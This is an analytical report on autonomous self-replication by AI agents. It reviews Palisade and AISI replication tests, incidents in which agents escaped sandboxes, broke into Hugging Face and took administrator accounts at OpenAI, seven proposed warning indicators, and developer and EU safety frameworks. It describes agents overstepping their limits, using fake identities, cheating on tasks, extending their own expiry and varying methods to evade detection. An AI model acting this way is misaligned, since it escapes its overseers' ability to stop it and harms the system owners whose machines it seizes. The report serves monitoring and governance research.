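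In Palisade's tests, the average success rate per step was much higher than the share of runs that succeeded overall. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each run, from finding the website to getting an answer from the copy. On average, 86% of the Opus 4.5 runs that reached one milestone reached the next. Only 16% of all Opus 4.5 runs reached the end, mainly because the copy answered in just 6 of the 26 runs in which the agent started it.

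The steps in a real task are seldom independent. A model that is good at configuring servers is probably also good at transferring files, so its chance of doing both is higher than the product of two average scores. Long tasks also bring problems that tests of separate steps miss. When Qwen's sub-agents failed, it was usually because the context window was full or a file transfer took too long.

Copies can also learn from each other. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports an experiment in which each generation of agents left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. If notes help this much outside the laboratory, a calculation that assumes each attempt is independent will underestimate what a group of copies can do.

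### Laboratory and real conditions

| Condition | In the tests | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fudan and Palisade supplied open weights; AISI's agents copied weights past simple security | Open weights are free to download; companies guard those of their hosted models |
| Hardware | Palisade's targets had enough GPUs and disk space | Few machines that an agent could reach have suitable GPUs, and renting one costs money |
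| Identity | Palisade's agents needed none; every model failed AISI's simulated check | Large cloud companies check new customers, but some smaller sellers do not |
| Defenses | One deliberate flaw or an open connection, with nobody watching | Firewalls and monitoring at many companies; often very little on cheap home devices |
| Survival after discovery | Palisade's runs ended once the copy worked | Owners, hosts and internet providers can disconnect a copy |

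Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thinks the results would look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Michał Woźniak, a security expert, sees no present danger to well-protected company networks or banks, as Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026) reports. Palisade acknowledges that its targets lacked the usual protections and that real websites rarely store the login details for their own server where an intruder could read them.

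O'Reilly also argues that moving about 100 gigabytes to every new machine would be conspicuous. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes. A monitoring system on an office network should notice that. But a replica would need the kind of server that companies use to run AI models, and large transfers are normal there, which weakens the argument. Agents in Palisade's tests also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a defender could not look for a single pattern.

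Finding a vulnerable server with GPUs may be harder than breaking into it. Palisade told its agents which machine to attack, and Air and colleagues think the search would probably be the main bottleneck in real conditions. Smaller models can run on more of these servers. Qwen3.6-27B needs one GPU that rents for $1 or $2 an hour, and it did better in the test than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two costlier GPUs.

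Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, expects criminals to use these abilities before any agent does so on its own. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and says that a model as large as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present. He seems right about who will act first, because a criminal can deal with the identity check and give the agent a list of targets, so the agent would work in conditions much closer to Palisade's.

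The tests provide the least information about whether copies would survive. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, far longer than the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took in their experiments. But a large model uses a GPU heavily, so the machine's owner may notice the slowdown or the electricity bill sooner than they would notice an ordinary intrusion.

Defenders have removed large infections before. *Anthropic предупреждает* gives the example of Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, of which internet providers cleaned up 92% in 14 days by isolating infected networks, or about 17% of the remaining infected devices each day. That rate alone would not keep up with copies like Palisade's. Even at a success rate of 9%, a copy that attacked a new machine every 50 minutes would produce two or three others a day, but only while it could find vulnerable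 machines with suitable GPUs. Each machine that an owner repaired would leave the remaining copies with fewer machines to spread to.

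## Which measurements would show movement toward replication

Companies often publish the share of new databases or deployments that agents create, but this share is a weak warning of replication. Suppose a hosting company's customers create 1,000 databases a day, 800 of them through agents, and a year later agents create all 1,000. The share has risen from 80% to 100%, but every database is still on a customer's account, where the customer can delete it. If people then go back to creating half the databases themselves, while a few agents open their own accounts and pay for databases there, the share falls to 50% even though there are now databases that no customer can delete.

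It would be more useful to know whether the principal can still take a resource back, and whether the agent would keep running if she did. Seven indicators come closer to measuring these, though most depend on records that companies keep private.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Headlines about "escaped" agents cover very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An agent breaks in when it gains unauthorized access to someone else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its own environment. OpenAI's agents did both in July, when they left their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's servers. Sourbut considers full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, but perhaps not far off.

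Autonomous replication counts as full escape because the copies would run where the developer could not stop them. An agent that infiltrates an organization from the inside could do great damage without leaving it.

An agent can also break into outside systems without escaping its containment. Anthropic's models did this at three organizations during misconfigured tests. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, groups that case separately from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents exploited a weakness in their containment. Another of Miner's groups is honeypot studies, which use a decoy to see what an agent will do. A count of "escapes" that included these studies would rise whenever researchers ran more of them.

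Sourbut points out that ordinary cybercrime already costs trillions of dollars a year and that society largely manages it, mostly by finding and fixing flaws. More break-ins by agents would therefore be a serious security problem but would not by themselves show that agents were getting closer to running without their developers.

### Who pays and who owns the account

For every resource an agent creates, an auditor can check whether the principal owns the account and pays for it. Cloud and payment companies have the account records, but they would need the harness maker or the customer to tell them which principal the agent was working for.

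A random audit would have to be large. If a fraction *q* of resources belong to someone other than the principal, the chance that an audit of *n* resources finds none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 10,000 resources found no mismatches, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million.

No provider has published such an audit. The known cases are the accounts and machines that agents took in July and a few agents with their own wallets. Behavior seen in tests may lead to more cases. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* lists creating fake identities among the things agents did in incidents this year, and an agent can use a fake identity to open an account that no principal owns.

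An account that an agent opened and then paid for over several months would be stronger evidence of movement toward replication than another stolen key. The owner of a stolen key may notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key, a risk the agent avoids by paying for its own account.

The most likely false alarm comes from an application-building service that holds databases for its users. The person who asked for the application doesn't pay for the database, but the service can still delete it. The website Rogue AI Agent Tracker includes "resource procurement" among the warning signs it tracks, but GPT-5.5 writes its posts without a human author, so the original reports are a safer source.

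### What keeps running after the task

A harness maker knows when a session ended, and a cloud company knows whether the resources from that session are still active. Together they could check after a day and again after a month, and sort the resources into those someone deleted, those a person chose to keep, and those nobody had decided about, which are the warning sign.

Even a small fraction can add up. If a company's agents create 1,000 resources a day, 1% of them stay on by accident, and each of these lasts 60 days, the company will have

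1,000 × 0.01 × 60 = 600

forgotten resources at any time.

Published reports describe single cases of forgotten resources but give no overall figure. Most of these resources are probably passive, like a test database. A forgotten machine that still had a harness, a working credential and access to a model would be much more worrying, especially if the agent on it had extended its own expiry date.

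The reminder server in the bicycle example would look like a warning sign to a cloud company because it runs for months after the session that created it, even though the developer wants it there. The company could avoid such false alarms by asking customers to confirm once a month which machines they still need.

### How long the chain of agents and credentials is

Agents can start other agents and create keys. An auditor can trace each agent or key back to the principal and count the steps. When the developer starts an agent and the agent creates a database key, the chain has two steps. If the agent also creates a key that it uses to start a second agent on a rented machine, and the second agent creates another key, the longest chain has four steps.

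A long chain of sub-agents and credentials matters only if the later ones keep working after someone cancels the first credential. A company can test this by canceling that credential in a practice account and recording what still works an hour later. A tree of sub-agents in one session should stop completely, however deep it is, but a separate key that an agent made for another user would still work.

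Cloud logs show which credential created another, and harnesses record which agent started another, but these records are kept separately. Nobody has published how long these chains of credentials or agents get in customers' accounts. The closest published measurement is Palisade's chain of copies across three machines. A chain in ordinary use that crossed into another company's account and kept running after the principal cancelled the first key would show movement toward replication.

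Investigators can also mistake servers for agents. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes thousands of actions in the July attack coming from many temporary server environments. Someone who saw only those servers might have counted each one as a replica, but the agents were running at OpenAI and stopped when their runs there ended.

### Whole replication in realistic tests

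Tests of separate steps help find weak points, but a warning should be based on a test of the whole replication process. In a realistic test, the agent would have to find a suitable machine without help, get past ordinary security and monitoring, and install a copy of itself that survives for a set time and then repeats the process. AISI, universities and independent groups such as Palisade could run this test on an isolated network built to resemble part of the internet.

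No published test meets all these conditions. The best result so far is the 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on Palisade's unguarded target.

The score that would matter depends on how long copies last. If a copy attacks *a* machines a day, succeeds with probability *s* each time, and survives for *T* days, it leaves on average

R = a × s × T

successors. The population grows if R is above 1. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the figure Air and colleagues cite. If that is also how long a copy lasts, and it attacks one machine a day, it needs to succeed only 10% of the time to replace itself. If defenders remove it after one day, it has to succeed every time. A score of 10% in a realistic test would therefore be more alarming than 81% in an easy one.

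Some reports of replication will be false alarms because an operator told the agent to copy itself, or because the agent added a copy to share a heavy workload. Researchers should publish the prompt, the number of failed runs and the owner of the weights so that readers can recognize these cases.

### The same result with open-weight models

The test should report a separate result for open-weight agents that copy their own weights. A provider can cut off a hosted model that passes, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

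This is the easiest indicator for outsiders to check, because they can download the weights and repeat the test without the developer's permission. In the latest result, Qwen3.6-27B scored 33% in Palisade's test, which used prepared targets. The important change would be a similar result in a realistic test, from a model small enough to run on hardware that is common outside AI companies.

Another useful measurement is the delay between the first hosted model that passes a given test and the first open-weight model that does. If the delay is eight months, defenders have about eight months to prepare after a hosted model passes. Anthropic roughly estimates that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which suggests that the delay between large and small open-weight models may also be short.

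A hosted agent that installs open weights could cause a false alarm about replication if someone counted its score as the open model's. A copy that runs too slowly to do any work, like the one on Anthropic's Android boxes, could also cause one.

### The share of its costs that an agent earns

An agent's self-funding can be expressed as

income from customers ÷ full running costs.

Income should exclude deposits from the owner and gains from speculative tokens. Costs should include the model, the server, fees and failed jobs, even if a sponsor pays for them.

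The agent's operator can calculate this directly. Payment companies and marketplaces see part of it. Anyone can see cryptocurrency arriving in a wallet, but not whether it came from a customer or the owner.

The closest available measurement comes from Benavides' blogging agent, whose reported income for one week was about 119% of its estimated model costs. That estimate uses the model price for a different agent and excludes hosting and failed attempts. If those cost another $50, income would be 92% of total costs. No independently checked figure exists for any agent.

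The important change would be many agents staying above 100% for several months with nobody topping up their wallets. Even then, they could grow in number only if they also earned enough to replace the copies that others shut down. A few good weeks would prove little, because a jump in the price of a memecoin could cause them.

### How long detection and removal take

The time from unauthorized acquisition to detection should be measured separately from the time to complete removal. In the June intrusion into OpenAI's package store, a security alert led staff to the test after about a day, but the agents kept their administrator accounts for nine days. Reporting only the detection time would make the response look much better than it was.

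The victim, the developer and any cloud company involved each know part of the timeline. In July, Hugging Face locked the agents out after two days, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In the wider set of incidents that Transformer reviewed, detection took days, and sometimes weeks or months.

These removal times are already long compared with the time an agent needs to copy itself. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so nine days would allow more than 200 generations if the agents kept finding suitable machines. Removal is therefore too slow today, and it matters whether it speeds up from days to hours before agents get better at replication.

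The published average detection time is too low because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. It will rise when a company searches its old logs and finds incidents it had missed. That rise could be a false alarm, since the company's security may be improving.

More disclosures will have a similar effect on incident counts. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September, OpenAI described six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior and announced a new system for disclosing them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving agents. Many of these may involve no resource. In a case OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient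 but never ran them, so there was nothing to remove.

### The seven indicators together

| Indicator | Who can observe it | Latest reading | Change that would matter | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources whose payer or owner is not the principal | Cloud and payment companies, with harness makers | No count; single cases | An agent pays for its own account for months | A service that holds databases for its users |
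| Resources active after the task | Harness makers and cloud companies | No count; single cases | A leftover machine still runs an agent | A server that the principal wants to keep |
| Longest chain of agents and credentials | Harness makers and cloud companies | None from deployment; three machines in a row in a test | A chain survives when the principal cancels the first key | A deep tree of sub-agents in one session |
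| Whole replication in realistic tests | AISI, universities, independent testers | No fully realistic test; 81% on an easy target | Each copy leaves more than one successor | A copy made on instruction or to share work |
| The same with open-weight models | Anyone with the weights and hardware | 33% on an easy target | Success in a realistic test on common hardware | A hosted agent that installs an open model |
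| Share of running costs earned | Operators; payment companies in part | No checked figure | Many agents above 100% for months | A speculative token or a hidden sponsor |
| Time to detection and removal | Victims, developers, cloud companies | Days, and sometimes weeks or months to detection | Removal slower or faster than copying | Old incidents found by a better search |

### What developers and the EU require

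Few of these indicators would require developers to act under their current rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists autonomous replication as a Research Category, which means OpenAI promises only to study the danger, develop tests and share summaries where feasible. OpenAI reserves stricter rules for its Tracked Categories, which it measures for each major release and which require added safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

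OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition excludes anything that depends on a capability in a Tracked Category, such as cybersecurity. An agent that spreads by hacking, as Palisade's agents did, might therefore not count, even if it spreads very well.

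If a model met the definition, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI requires the harm in such a category to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI judged that the threat model was not mature enough. Realistic tests would help settle whether replication is measurable, and removal times would be evidence on whether it can be remedied.

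Cybersecurity shows what a Tracked Category can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, the higher of two thresholds. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, and was preparing another version of the framework. A written threshold also lets outsiders check whether a model may have crossed it. After the July attack, experts told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that OpenAI's models might have crossed one. Nobody could make that argument about replication, which has no such threshold.

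Anthropic has moved in the same direction, and replication is no longer among the thresholds for stronger safeguards in its policy.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The September 2025 version has no such threshold. Its closest equivalent covers models that are stealthy enough, and understand their own situation well enough, to undermine human control.

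Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess the broader risk of loss of control, and self-replication is one of the capabilities they should consider. They set their own risk levels, so the code has no common threshold for replication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, covers loss of control as one of its main risks.

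| Framework | Threshold for replication | Required test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A definition, but no level that triggers safeguards | None for each release; OpenAI promises to develop tests | Replication may become a Tracked Category |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None that triggers stronger safeguards | None tied to such a threshold | None specific to replication |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None; the nearest concerns undermining human control | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Extra measures, such as monitoring the model's reasoning |
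| EU code, July 2025 | Each company sets its own levels for loss of control | Evaluation of the risk, usually with outside evaluators | The company must reduce the risk to a level it can justify as acceptable |

The EU code also has the reporting duty most likely to produce data on removal times. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, within five days of learning about it. But an agent that installs an open-weight model on a stolen machine instead of copying its own weights might not fit that description, and Opus 4.6 did something close to this in Palisade's test.

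### Which danger comes first

Researchers disagree about whether replication deserves so much attention. Those who think it does argue that most other safeguards depend on being able to stop an agent, and that people would lose this ability if there were a population of independent copies. In its November 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR traced how a leaked or openly released model could lead to agents that earn money, buy computing power and hide it from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

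That income depends on a model good enough to take market share from experienced criminals, and the existing tests do not measure that.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the emphasis on emerging threats such as replication in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Others thought a Research Category was too weak. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi argues that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, above all for autonomous replication. He has a point, since a capable agent may find a route that no evaluator described. But a company can't measure a threat that nobody has described, so evaluators still have to turn a general worry into tests before it can delay a release.

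People who worry most about misuse can point to cases that have already happened. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to automate intrusions from the first search for targets to the theft of data. When a criminal supplies the money, accounts and targets, such agents don't have to do the hardest parts of replication, and the criminal may have no interest in agents that keep their own earnings.

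This makes misuse the more likely early harm, but misuse could also lead to loss of control, because a criminal who wants agents that survive police raids would have good reason to make them replicate.

Researchers at Redwood Research are more concerned about what agents might do inside an AI company. Their essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses "rogue deployment" for an AI that runs without the usual safety measures. A later essay, *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, argues that a rogue deployment in the company's own data center can be substantially worse than one on an outside server, because the AI might get far more computing power and could interfere with important work. The AI also wouldn't have to move its weights past the company's security, rent a machine or earn anything.

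80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 work on whether agents could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies. It traces a motive to training, which rewards agents for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that wants more computing power to finish a task has a reason to take it from its developer, the nearest source.

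The July incident is some evidence for this view, because agents made themselves administrators inside OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hindustan Times quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of a "big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. The accounts, containers and secrets listed in OpenAI's report suggest a smaller loss of control, but administrator access could have let the agents do more.

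Unauthorized access is no less dangerous when an agent is only trying to finish a task. An agent could copy itself for that reason just as it could to survive, and the owner of the machine would have the same trouble removing it. Some experts reject the idea that these agents went rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American, says the agent did what it was asked to do and found a way to cheat, which is a reasonable description of the motive.

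The order of the threats affects which indicators are useful. In a rogue deployment inside OpenAI, the company would own every machine and pay every bill, so a count of resources with an outside payer would stay at zero. An outside tester would also see nothing. The chain of credentials and the time to removal would still give some warning, but the most direct check would be to compare every job running in the data center with the authorized jobs. Only the company can make that comparison, unless it gives outside evaluators access.
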